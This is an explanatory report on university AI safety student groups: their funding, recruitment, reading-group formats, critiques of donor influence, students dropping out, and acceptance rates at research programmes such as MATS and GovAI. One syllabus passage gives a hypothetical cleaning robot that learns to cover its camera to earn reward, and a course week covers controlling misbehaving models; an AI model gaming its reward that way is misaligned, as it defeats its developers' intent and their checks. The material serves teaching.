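The $50 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Kairos in 2026 covers all of Kairos's work for two years. That work includes short workshops, a new incubator for non-profits, and SPAR, the part-time research programme, whose applications more than doubled in six months. Kairos has not published the share for student clubs. Even so, $25 million a year is a large sum for this field. Open Philanthropy recorded about $6.8 million in total funding for student organisers from 2022 to 2024. Kairos wants to use some of the new money to pay regional organisers who each look after several groups, to host organisers who want to learn from another group, and to support more student-run events.

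One reason for spending more on students is that Kairos now thinks they become useful sooner. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, which makes training a second-year undergraduate look like a poor investment if very powerful AI is only a few years off. Kairos considered a major change of direction because of that estimate. It now estimates five to nine months, though this is its own judgement and applies only to roughly the best 30 per cent of Pathfinder participants and the best tenth of those in SPAR. Kairos attributes the shorter time partly to more people making risky moves, such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety, where the student bears the risk if the job doesn't last.

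EA groups were also recruiting hard. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a call for organisers in summer 2026, described the movement as having plenty of donations from people newly rich from AI but too few people to use the money well. It invited AI safety groups to host EA meetups at colleges without an EA group. By September, Astral Codex Ten listed 79 meetups at universities in 15 countries, with Joseph Kostousov as the contact for Toronto. AI safety and EA clubs are now funded through separate channels, but they can still share an organiser.

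### Finding founders for schools without a group

While Pathfinder helps students who have already decided to start a group, the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who haven't. Its leaders are Jason Chin, who founded the University of Virginia's AI safety initiative, and Thomas Rodskog, who founded the group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They estimate that even among the top 30 American universities, about 200,000 students attend a school without a group.

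They think that capable founders already exist at these places but that the demands of starting a group put them off. A founder has to speak in public and become known on campus as "the AI safety person", usually alone and before feeling expert enough to lead anyone. The work also takes a lot of time, and the students best suited to it tend to be busy with other ambitious plans. The initiative offers advice and is considering doing some of the early organising itself or sending volunteers from other groups. It deliberately sets a low bar for referrals and welcomes even students with no interest in AI safety, because they may know a founder or be willing to post on a mailing list.

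The initiative has 36 priority schools, including Duke, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania, two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman, and small colleges such as Williams and Grinnell. In August 2026, *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn* appealed for organisers and discussion leaders to revive the group at Penn. It thanks Rodskog and the initiative for pushing its organisers to begin, and people at EA conferences for telling them they should. It is too early to say whether the group will last.

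If the initiative succeeds, the count of 37 will rise, but it will be weaker evidence of student demand, because an outside organisation will have searched campuses for people to found the new groups. In 2022, a group existed only if a student there had wanted one badly enough to start it.

### The dispute over donor influence

A Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku, published in July 2023, set off the public argument. It described rich technology donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to prioritize the threat of rogue AI over other threats. According to the report, Open Philanthropy recognized in 2016 that worrying about such risks brought little status or money, so it set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from within. Universities offered it both recruits and prestige.

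Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on this pipeline. The employee who replied accepted the number but said it covered all of the foundation's AI spending over eight years, counting its EA and existential-risk work as partly about AI. Student groups and courses had received less than 5 per cent of that, or under $25 million. This is an important correction to the size of the campaign but a weaker answer to the charge of influence, because a few thousand dollars for dinners and a retreat can make one club much more attractive than others.

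Paul Edwards, who helped to found Stanford's existential-risk programme, complained that no outside experts had checked the work on online forums. Writers revised their posts in response to comments, which worked like a kind of peer review and produced very readable results, but he called it an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Some of this separation from academia was deliberate. In his plan for the Stanford group, published in 2022, Mukobi wrote that it would put students first and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, argued that the movement had gained influence through its social life and the resources that donors supplied, including the shared curriculum. A student could learn the subject from sympathetic readings, discuss it with sympathetic people and find work through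 them without ever meeting a well-informed opponent.

Students replied that they had their own reasons. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish, but the problem seemed to him "really, really important". Kostousov gave a similar reason for starting the Toronto group three years later, calling the issue urgent and rather neglected. Steve Luby, Edwards's co-teacher, found the arguments about AI persuasive and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but because of ChatGPT he had become convinced that there should be room for AI safety.

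Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered the objection that all this distracts from harms AI already causes. He said that those harms deserve a strong response, and that algorithmic racism and a future catastrophe would both come from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. The foundation had concentrated on future risks partly because others were neglecting them. Levine's explanation is plausible for a mortgage model that turns out to be biased, but it doesn't cover another of the critics' examples, companies that use artists' work without paying, because those systems do what their makers wanted.

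The programmes' rules are the best evidence that the funder shapes what students study. Pathfinder offers money and a mentor to students who want to start a club about AI safety, but not to those who want to start one about nuclear war. An outside group may even seek out students to start an AI safety club. Kairos also thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans, so the funder still influenced decisions after the 2025 handover. This doesn't show that students are insincere, and many would be interested in AI anyway. But more students will probably study a risk if its club gets dinners, books and a retreat while a club on another risk gets nothing.

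Edwards's worry about the missing academics has become less serious at some universities. In 2023 he already expected Stanford's computer science department to have an alignment class, taught by a postdoctoral fellow. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is in at least its second year. Its lectures cover cyberattacks, economic effects and regulation as well as alignment, and applicants must complete an assignment before the course begins. AI companies, as well as philanthropists who fear AI, now pay for student AI events. OpenAI's *Student Collective* gives undergraduates funding and training to run four workshops a semester, where other students learn to use ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool.

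In October 2026, the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* made a harsher criticism. It alleged that a network of effective altruists, with Coefficient Giving among its funders, had exploited the Hugging Face incident to build support for slowing AI down. The article is about national politics and barely discusses campus clubs, but it mentions some people's past ties to them. For example, it points out that Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, started the EA society at Exeter in 2015.

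Both sides accept that the pipeline exists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that people from the resulting pipeline now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Stanford Review infers a coordinated plan mainly from past jobs, political donations, forum accounts and the timing of posts and interviews. Most of those links would exist without any plan, because student societies and a handful of funders brought many of these people into a small field where they were bound to know one another.

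## What happens in a student group

Organisers of AI safety groups write long accounts of their semesters for one another, and some are frank about what went wrong. Students at Harvard and MIT wrote about autumn 2022, and students at Georgia Tech wrote about 2024–25 and 2025–26. Organisers from 13 groups also pooled their opinions in a guide, after around 15 organisers had voted on a list of claims at a workshop. All of these people wanted their groups to succeed, so they are more reliable about the weekly routine and their own mistakes than about how much good they did.

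### Filling the room

A semester usually starts with a mass email, which the organisers behind the guide think works very well wherever a university allows it. In 2022, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the Harvard and MIT organisers also advertised on the course sites and chat channels of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, then asked well-connected students to message their friends, including people they did problem sets with. They presented alignment as an unusually interesting technical problem that was also very important. At Stanford, students could get course credit for the AI safety group's seminar, the Anchorage Daily News reported.

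Georgia Tech's organisers think students judge a club against the prestigious careers it wants them to reconsider. A typo on a poster, a broken QR code or food that never arrives may put someone off before the first discussion.

Next, applicants fill in a form. The organisers at the workshop liked forms that take at least 15 minutes, because the least motivated applicants give up on them and would probably have dropped out of the course anyway. Organisers then sort the people they accept into small cohorts that meet every week. AISST, the Harvard group, asks applicants when they are free and sometimes puts people with similar experience together. It expects applicants to know the basics of machine learning, which MIT's course does not require.

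Organisers also plan for participants to drop out. Those at Georgia Tech found that discussions work best with five or six people, and they advise starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 to end up with that many.

### Reading in silence over dinner

The early courses required students to read at home before each discussion, but many didn't do the reading. Harvard's group avoided this problem from its first semester, in spring 2022, by having everyone read during the meeting. Members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, ate dinner, and spent about half the time reading in silence before discussing the material. The founder also messaged most members before most meetings, especially those he thought might not come.

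That autumn the Harvard and MIT organisers did the same with their introductory course, extending it from seven meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours so that students could do all the reading during them. In a typical session students eat, read a printed article, discuss it with a facilitator and go on to the next one. Organisers print the articles because laptops may distract students. Some people had worried that two hours would be tiring, but the organisers saw no sign of this, which they thought might be because students alternated between reading and talking.

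At the workshop, nine organisers favoured reading in the session and two opposed it, although perhaps most groups still set homework. Georgia Tech did so in 2025–26, and many of its fellows stopped doing the reading or stopped coming. Its organisers are now considering longer sessions that include the reading. In Buenos Aires, most participants read the material but almost nobody did the exercises. Organisers there split each class in two. Those who had prepared went straight to open questions, and the others got a short summary first.

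The quality of the discussion depends a good deal on who leads it. At Harvard and MIT in 2022, all but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's subject, and most were doctoral students. A new group at a university without such researchers has to rely on students who took the course a semester earlier.

### Eight weeks of material

The autumn 2025 syllabus from TAISI, a group in Toronto, is typical, partly because it is almost a copy of BlueDot's online alignment course. The right-hand column explains the terms.

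| Week | Topic | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large language models | How systems such as ChatGPT learn to produce text |
| 2 | AI alignment | Why an AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend |
| 3 | Learning from human or AI feedback | Training a model to give answers that people, or another model, rate highly |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | How people can supervise AI work that is too long or difficult for them to check unaided |
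| 5 | Robustness, unlearning and control | Making models resist attack, removing dangerous knowledge, and limiting the harm a misbehaving model can do |
| 6 | Mechanistic interpretability | Finding out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour |
| 7 | Technical governance | Technical methods for making and enforcing rules about AI |
| 8 | Contributing to AI safety | What to do next |

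MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the group's spring 2026 syllabus, divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving a system a goal that matches what its developers want. If they reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, it may learn to cover the camera. Inner alignment means getting the system to learn the intended goal rather than another aim that produces the same behaviour during training.

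Policy courses start more gently. In the first week of AISST's summer 2025 policy course, fellows watched twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, then read a five-minute summary of AI and national security and an eight-minute article on why AI progress was unlikely to slow. BASIS, another student group, adapted the Harvard group's syllabus for its own policy course that autumn.

With so much copying, a few people's choice of readings reaches students at many universities. Toronto's list has no week on the case against expecting a catastrophe, though the subject may come up in other weeks. But organisers do change the readings. At Harvard and MIT, they watched how the groups that met early in the week responded to an article, and tried to replace it before the other groups met if students got little from it. Sometimes they gave different groups different articles and compared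 the results. They were testing which readings students learned from and enjoyed, but enjoying an argument is weak evidence that it is right.

### From the course to the group

Some students finish the course and leave. Organisers say they want to find those who will stay involved. When Gabriel Mukobi announced the Stanford group in 2022, he drew it as a tree, with a broad range of students as the soil and the most promising as roots that would feed the trunk.

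The main method is conversation. Georgia Tech's leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with new people, because they don't believe that blogs and talks are enough to change someone's career plans. Their best example is a student called Parv, who had dinner with a co-director and was helping to run the group within about a week. He later did a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at the AI testing organisation METR.

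Student groups also run retreats, which are more intense than their regular activities. The Harvard and MIT groups hold joint retreats each semester, and students at some of them have built from scratch a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Outside organisations host retreats too, including the Global Challenges Project, which runs three-day workshops on existential risk and covers students' expenses.

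Students become members after the course. The organisers at the workshop agreed unanimously that groups should be selective about members, hold members-only events, and remove people who stop taking part. At first, in 2022, Harvard's only test was whether a student was considering a career in alignment. MIT AI Alignment's application now has technical and non-technical parts, and students from other universities can apply if they are in the Boston area. Georgia Tech gives people who want to help run the group a two-week trial to see how quickly they reply and whether they finish tasks.

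Some groups offer graduates a harder course. In CAIAC's eight-week *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, students build neural networks and test models, with about three hours of independent work a week. Other graduates go on to a research project if the group can find a supervisor.

### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

At the start of that semester, about 15 Harvard and MIT students met once a week to read papers on AI alignment. Three months later they had two large organisations. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course, and the organisers enrolled about 130, including some postdoctoral researchers, in 13 weekly groups.

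More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the programmes, and several worked on them more or less full time. They opened an office at Harvard, held weekly socials there, ran two policy groups and brought in researchers to answer questions. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had built up Stanford's programmes, helped to run two retreats that 85 people attended, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they were now much more likely to work on alignment or something related. The organisers found this very encouraging, though some people who say this after a retreat don't follow through.

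By the time the organisers wrote their account, about 60 of the 130 (46 per cent) were still attending, fewer than five for each of the original 13 groups. MIT's programmes lost many more people than Harvard's. The organisers weren't sure why, but they suspected it was partly because MIT's programmes had started later, had no office and met in classrooms all over campus, and because fewer friends had joined together. They also wondered whether MIT students particularly disliked reading groups. Since these differences all occurred at once, one can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

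Some fellows may have left because of the order of the syllabus. Many said their favourite part was recent research on the inner workings of neural networks, but this didn't come until the seventh and eighth weeks, when many people had left. Only those who stayed could name it as a favourite, so the others might have left even if it had come earlier.

The organisers also thought they had put too much effort into beginners. They had planned to spend more time on technical training and research, but they had so many good applicants that the introductory course took priority. The MIT group did not hold advanced meetings for committed students until late in the term. A programme that matched 20 students with research mentors started in late October, too late for most of them to do much research. One organiser guessed that it had six to ten projects and that most of their value was in what the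 students learned. When he pitched some of the projects, he told students that the results probably wouldn't help alignment.

By March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, members of the Harvard group had developed new methods for detecting strange behaviour in AI systems and looked for the parts of a system responsible for particular behaviours. Some of them were already graduate students in the field. Harvard and MIT had an office, full-time organisers and doctoral students to lead discussions, which gave them a start that few other universities could match.

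### Georgia Tech's shortage of mentors

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative also attracted many beginners. In 2024–25 it received more than 160 applications for a six-week technical course and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. The organisers estimate that over 90 per cent of their engaged members and organisers had taken the course, but that fewer than 20 per cent of those who took it became engaged members.

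Students who did want to go further had few options. No professor at Georgia Tech was actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR, the large part-time research programme, filled up quickly. The organisers therefore tried having professors mentor projects while experienced student organisers managed them day to day. In April 2025 they invited students to take part. Over 30 responded, and six projects ran that summer.

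The group also tried to reach students who would never sign up for a reading group by running a safety track at the university's main AI hackathon, a weekend-style contest in which teams build software. According to Yixiong Hao, the group's co-director, about 350 people took part in the hackathon and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, about 50 people, entered the safety track, which asked them to design tests of AI models' dangerous or otherwise interesting abilities. Hao's account described six of the entries as solid. These included a benchmark of how well models withstand attacks in sensitive settings and a test that put AI agents into cooperative games. The rest were mostly irrelevant, because a team could enter one project in as many tracks as it liked.

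Hao estimates that about 100 people had slight contact with AI safety at the event and about 20 engaged with it properly. He thinks a stall on the first day, when everyone checked in, would have doubled the number of good entries. The talks and workshops drew about 30 people each, but participants complained that they took time away from building. One lesson he drew for other groups was that people do not like reading.

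For 2025–26 the organisers decided to spend less time training new undergraduates and more time assembling strong teams and involving professors. They thought the undergraduates would soon learn the same skills elsewhere. They had their most experienced organisers focus on the people they thought most promising, and paired each new organiser with an older one for regular talks. Meetings with about eight more professors led to several new projects and a free room, and at least six faculty members promised to contribute to a research centre.

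Other attempts failed. About 40 people joined groups for teaching themselves machine learning, but only two of them still work with the initiative, which has now ended the scheme. The organisers mentored six research projects themselves and expect only two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. They also asked students to choose SPAR mentors, propose ideas and spend a week or two on them, and offered help finding a supervisor afterwards, but nobody went on to pursue a project.

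Even so, the organisers report that more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year, and they call this an outlier for the group. Destinations included MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, the American Enterprise Institute and the Georgia House of Representatives. A "placement" can therefore be a job or a few months of further training. Later programmes, such as research fellowships, count some of the same people, so adding their successes to those of student groups would count these people twice.

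The organisers credit much of their success to investing in exceptional people and talking to them often. They may well be right, but they also report that almost everyone in the group who won a competitive place, or seems likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. Some of the success of the people they invested in may therefore be a selection effect rather than a result of the conversations.

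The two are hard to separate in Glenn Matlin's case. He was a doctoral student in computer science with his own research when the organisers first met him, and they count his later place at MATS as a success of one-to-one meetings. Matlin told Georgia Tech that reviewing research for the group's fellowship had helped him to apply. But he also calls the group "a third lab" from which he recruits students for his own projects, so he was helping the group as well as benefiting from it. Ishan Khire, who joined in his first year, met a professor through the group and began research with him on predicting protein structure. This benefited Khire, though the research isn't obviously AI safety.

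More students might also have found places in 2025–26 simply because the research programmes were expanding. The least successful groups are also less likely to write anything. The guide draws on seven written accounts, though organisers at 11 universities were asked for them.

### Where organisers disagree

The organisers at the workshop voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half the applicants to an introductory course if enough people apply. Georgia Tech's group turned away most of its applicants in autumn 2025 for lack of room, and its organisers now regret losing several great ones. They think they are not very good at predicting from an application form who will do well, so they recommend running more courses as long as promising people apply. According to the guide, exclusivity attracts students on some campuses and puts them off on others.

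Organisers argued more about whom to select. One proposal was to put talent ahead of motivation, for example by rejecting an applicant to a technical course who was very keen but had never studied computer science. Three organisers agreed, nine disagreed, and all wanted to discuss it further.

Most groups began with technical courses, and some organisers doubt that a policy course is worth the trouble. A founder of the University of Southern California's group asked the Harvard and MIT organisers whether he should recruit policy students at all, since his members were all stronger in technical subjects. But policy courses kept a larger share of their students at Harvard and MIT and at Georgia Tech. At Harvard and MIT in 2022, 14 of the 15 people who started the policy course were still attending when fewer than half remained in the technical one. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, policy cohorts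 finished at about 85 per cent of their original size and technical cohorts at about 50 per cent. The policy courses were much smaller, and Georgia Tech's accepted a smaller share of its applicants in autumn, so their students may have been keener from the start.

Technical organisers don't agree on what to teach either. The Harvard and MIT organisers wanted to reach the technical research sooner because students liked it, while Georgia Tech's are moving towards strategy and the reasons for caring about AI safety. The organiser in Southern California had already found that his students preferred the coding exercises, but many still didn't believe that AI posed an existential risk and so might have no reason to change their careers. He planned to spend more time on the arguments.

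The dispute is partly about how soon to mention catastrophe. By the time of the workshop, almost all the organisers had rejected the 2022 advice to keep existential risk out of advertisements. But when asked whether outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy", they voted no by eight to three and a half, counting half-votes. The question combined honesty with gloom, so those who voted no may have objected only to the gloom.

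In Buenos Aires the organisers advertised a course on AI's risks and effects on society, and let the readings introduce the worst cases gradually. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she had expected. She kept coming, but others might reasonably feel that the organisers should have told them about the worst cases at the start.

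### Social pressure

The most detailed complaint from an insider comes from an effective altruism (EA) group rather than an AI safety club. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's EA group described how he came to believe in AI risk. Three months after joining, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone he spoke to said that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded. He went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first, and several months later he decided that he had been "duped".

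His argument is about how people came to change their minds. A newcomer at a five-day retreat hears confident claims from impressive people and has no time to read the other side. Agreeing with the hosts also helps the newcomer make friends, and disagreeing is uncomfortable. Afterwards, he found that people expected him to explain any doubts about AI risk but never asked him to defend his belief in it.

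He also admitted doing the same to others. At the end of a course he led, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two, neither of whom had any background in AI, said AI safety. He encouraged the last two to apply for conferences and workshops, and did not follow up with the other three. If a leader did this every semester, the group would gain more and more members who think alike, even if nobody changed anyone's mind. He suspected this himself, and wrote that he probably overestimated how much course leaders influence people who already see the world in a similar way.

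One person who replied had felt similar pressure, and worried that he would hold very different views if he had spent time with different people. He pointed out that organisers can easily count new AI safety researchers but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, leaving effective altruism free to consider other problems. Funding for student groups has since moved roughly in that direction. An AI safety club is open about which problem it has chosen, but its members can still defer to one another about how bad the problem is.

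The leader of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team also replied. She shared the concern, and said that one of the most common reasons for refusing to support a group was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. But she defended retreats, because students rarely get time to think about large questions or meet people who have acted on their answers. Her own first retreats had been intense and had often made her feel that she didn't belong, but she didn't regret them. She thought it was important for students to have friends outside the group to go back to. That seems sensible, but keeping those friends is harder for a student whose club provides her office, her dinners and most of her social life.

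They disagreed about money too. The former president said his pay was outrageous and hadn't made him take the job more seriously. He thought only students who needed the money should get it. She had worked several part-time jobs at university, and being paid to run her group let her spend that time on it instead. Both accounts are believable, and they fit his proposal better than a large stipend for everyone.

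### Leaving university

A student who expects very powerful AI within a few years may wonder whether to finish a degree, even if no student group has suggested the idea. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 was considering leaving or changing subject because AI might ruin the job market. The student wanted to help with AI safety but didn't expect to become a brilliant researcher and could not finish a doctorate before 2031.

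People in the field give conflicting advice about dropping out of university. One person who replied to *Dropping out isn't a plan* objected to the idea that students should leave only for a definite job. He argued that few students have such an offer, and that leaving may be their first chance to decide for themselves how to spend their time. Another was happy for students to leave if an alignment organisation wanted to hire them. But he thought many students should stay if they were not yet good enough to be hired, did not particularly dislike university and had no particular talent for starting companies. He thought the case for staying was even stronger for foreign students who need an American visa.

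An organiser at the University of Chicago knew of three students who had dropped out. In his experience, the students most serious about having an effect before very powerful AI arrives tend to leave, so he thinks a group should plan for those who remain and assume they have at least five years. His group gives inexperienced students their first research project. He thinks this brings them about a year closer to a job in AI safety, which is still three or more years away for a beginner. He admitted he was biased, because he thinks very short timelines are much less likely than most organisers do.

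In 2026 a Georgia Tech student who had just finished the first year wrote *Arguments for and against me dropping out*. The student estimated putting about 65 per cent of full effort into classes in the first semester and about 40 per cent in the second, as organising and AI safety took up more time, and planned about 15 per cent for the third, or roughly one class. On these figures, dropping out would change less than it seems to, because the student was already putting less than half of full effort into classes.

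The student's reasons for leaving were that time might be short, their courses had been less useful than AI safety work, and most people in the field were in Berkeley and Washington rather than Atlanta. The student hoped to work as a generalist, someone who runs projects instead of doing research, and thought a degree mattered less for that. The reasons against leaving were immaturity, duties to people in Atlanta, and the possibility that AI safety is too hard for someone who has only taken introductory classes. The student also conceded that their belief in short timelines, one of the main reasons for going, was "pretty unprincipled".

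One reader suggested an easier subject that would take perhaps 15 hours a week. He said a respectable degree would be good insurance if AI took longer than expected, and that college had been "super fun". He added that he was biased because he liked college and was skeptical of short timelines. The student planned to decide by the end of the year.

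## How hard the programmes are to enter

Anyone can go to a club's first meeting, and about half of the students who apply for Harvard's introductory courses get a place. The research programmes are much harder to enter, rejecting roughly nine in ten applicants or more.

### Applications and places

AISST, the Harvard student group that runs the courses, reports over a hundred applicants a semester for its technical course, and its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* gives a similar number for the policy course. Each course accepts about half. These figures may be old, because the technical course's page invites applications for spring 2026 but lists no past courses after autumn 2023. The joint Harvard and MIT course accepted a similar share of its applicants in autumn 2022. Some introductory courses are harder to enter. In summer 2020, Yale's EA group opened its fellowship to students from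 elsewhere, received over 80 applications and admitted about 15 people, according to *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*.

SPAR, the part-time research programme, received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos, which runs it, expects to accept well over 500 people. GovAI's three-month policy fellowships received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly double the 9,700 of the year before, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

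Before its 2026 rounds, MATS said that it selected about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned page that is not on MATS's website, gives the number of applicants that summer as 2,203. That would be about 5 per cent of applicants selected, which is within MATS's earlier range, so the count is at least plausible.

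| Stage | Programme | Date | Applications | Places | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | AISST, technical course | Possibly 2022–23 | over 100 a semester | about half | about 50% |
| Introductory | AISST, policy course | Undated | over 100 | about half | about 50% |
| Introductory | Yale EA fellowship | Summer 2020 | over 80 | about 15 | about a fifth |
| Research, part-time | SPAR (Kairos) | Latest round, 2026 | 6,000 | well over 500 expected | over 8% |
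| Research, full-time | MATS, its own figure | Before 2026 | – | – | 4–7% |
| Research, full-time | MATS | Summer 2026 | about 2,200 (unsigned count) | 120 | about 5% |
| Research, full-time | GovAI | 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| Research, full-time | GovAI | 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% |

Some of these applications probably came from the same people. GovAI's 18,000 covers three rounds, and the report doesn't say whether someone who applied to two of them counts once. If every applicant had entered all three, 6,000 people would have competed and 1.35 per cent would have got in, which is still the lowest rate in the table. (The number of fellows is uncertain too. The report gives 81 in one place and 74 in the director's introduction.)

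Repeat counting could matter much more for SPAR, where each project has its own mentor. Kairos doesn't say whether the 6,000 are people or applications to particular projects. If they are applications, and the average person made three, only 2,000 people applied and at least a quarter will get in. Harvard students can take both introductory courses, so some may be counted in both of AISST's totals.

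Adding up several years of applications would count many people more than once, because people reapply. About 26 per cent of MATS's summer 2026 applicants (569 people) had applied to an earlier round, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, from the same unsigned site. MATS also lets people who applied for summer reuse their answers for autumn.

Programmes also have very different applicant pools. The Stanford fellowship received at least 164 applications for summer 2026, all from a single university, while XLab in Chicago was open to students from any American university in 2025.

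Most of the larger programmes have been adding places, though not always as fast as applications have grown. MATS accepted 77 people for winter 2024–25, fewer than it had hoped, and MATS's *Summer 2025* records 98 for the following summer. If the counts in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* are right, completed applications rose from 878 in that winter round to 2,210 in summer 2026, and the acceptance rate fell from about 9 per cent to about 5. That page is unsigned, and its text reports a rise in the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, while its table shows a fall from 44 to 35 per cent. GovAI's acceptance rate rose slightly even though its applications nearly doubled. It reports that its 81 fellows were a 125 per cent increase, which implies that it had 36 in 2024.

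### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

Applications for the summer 2026 round of MATS opened on 16 December and closed on 18 January. Applicants first filled in a general form about their background and motivation. MATS had shortened the form that year and expected it to take one to two hours. Applicants chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas of research such as theory or policy. MATS did not allow them to use a language model for any part of the form and warned that it might disqualify people who did.

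Applicants who passed the first stage could then apply to any number of streams within their tracks. A stream is a group of projects on one research agenda, under one or more mentors. MATS compares applying to streams with applying to doctoral supervisors. From late January to March, applicants took further tests, which depended on the mentors they had chosen. Many technical streams use a standard coding test. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asks for about 12 hours of research. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for letters, and says that specific references from known researchers carry weight.

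MATS mentors look for different skills. In one theoretical stream, fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", while mentors in a stream on AI control look for solid Python programming. Most streams interview their finalists, and MATS planned to send decisions between mid-March and early April.

According to the unsigned site, language models screened the applications before mentors saw them. A model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of the 2,203. Models then scored the rest against written criteria. For empirical research, half of the score came from research skills, 35 per cent from technical ability and 15 per cent from soft skills. The research part was reduced by up to 40 per cent if the applicant's experience was far from the work of the streams, so a good physicist with no machine learning experience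 could lose many points.

After that stage, 804 people remained. Streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. By this account, automated scoring removed more people than the mentors did, though the mentors rejected a larger share of the applicants they considered.

MATS's own pages confirm that applicants filled in a form and took tests before mentors chose among them, but they don't describe scoring by language models. They also list seven tracks, while the unsigned site lists five, though MATS may have changed them between rounds. If the site's account is accurate, MATS used a language model to grade applicants but did not allow them to use one. The site's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions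 are worth pursuing, had a separate grade for people suspected of cheating with AI. Kairos says the surge in applications has forced it to automate much of its screening.

For autumn 2026, MATS applicants took standard assessments immediately after completing the general form. Those who did well then ranked the streams they wanted, and interviews came last.

### Five applications at 8 per cent

Suppose that Ruth, the invented student, applies to five research programmes that each accept 8 per cent of applicants. Her chance of rejection from each is 92 per cent. If the five decisions are independent, her chance of rejection from all five is 0.92 to the fifth power, or about 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of at least one place.

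The decisions are not independent, because Ruth applies each time with the same referees, the same half-finished paper and the same weak coding. If all five programmes judged her in exactly the same way, applying to all of them would give her the same 8 per cent chance of getting in as applying to one.

The truth is probably in between. If a fifth of applicants are strong and have a 30 per cent chance at each programme, and the rest have a 2.5 per cent chance, the average is still 8 per cent. If everyone applies to all five, a strong applicant has an 83 per cent chance of at least one place, a weaker one has a 12 per cent chance, and the average across all applicants is 26 per cent.

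Each result also helps predict the next one. In this example, someone with four rejections is more likely to be one of the weaker applicants, and her chance at the fifth programme drops to about 4 per cent. Someone with one offer has a 23 per cent chance at the next programme. This is how a few people get several offers while most get none. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had twelve interviews with mentors in a single round and received five offers, which was unusual, and then turned MATS down for something else.

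Applying to more streams within MATS helps for similar reasons, but only up to a point, because some mentors share an application or test. One large stream uses a single application for all its mentors. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, interviews people who took Nanda's test but whom Nanda could not accept, so an applicant's work on that test can help or hurt their chances with both mentors.

A student has good reason to apply to several summer programmes. But a fifth application improves her chances less than the acceptance rates suggest, especially after four rejections, and she may do better to spend some of that time finishing a paper.

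### Do admission scores predict anything?

Yale's effective altruism group used to advise other groups to be selective. Then its organisers noticed that a couple of people who had barely got into the fellowship had become extremely involved, so they checked whether the scores they gave applicants had predicted involvement.

Interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the top 15 or so got in. The organisers later ranked the fellows in each cohort by how involved they became, from running the group down to "Dropped out of the fellowship never to be seen again". They compared this ranking with the ranking by interview score using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

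| Cohort | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers concluded that their scoring had failed and advised other groups with room for more people to stop following the organisers' earlier advice. They planned to accept everyone above a basic standard. If more than 30 people met it, the extra ones would be guaranteed a place in a later round if they reapplied.

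Readers objected that the analysis included only people who had been good enough to get in, a problem statisticians call range restriction. One compared it to professional basketball. Height has little to do with pay among NBA players because nearly all of them are tall, but a team would still be foolish to ignore height when it recruits.

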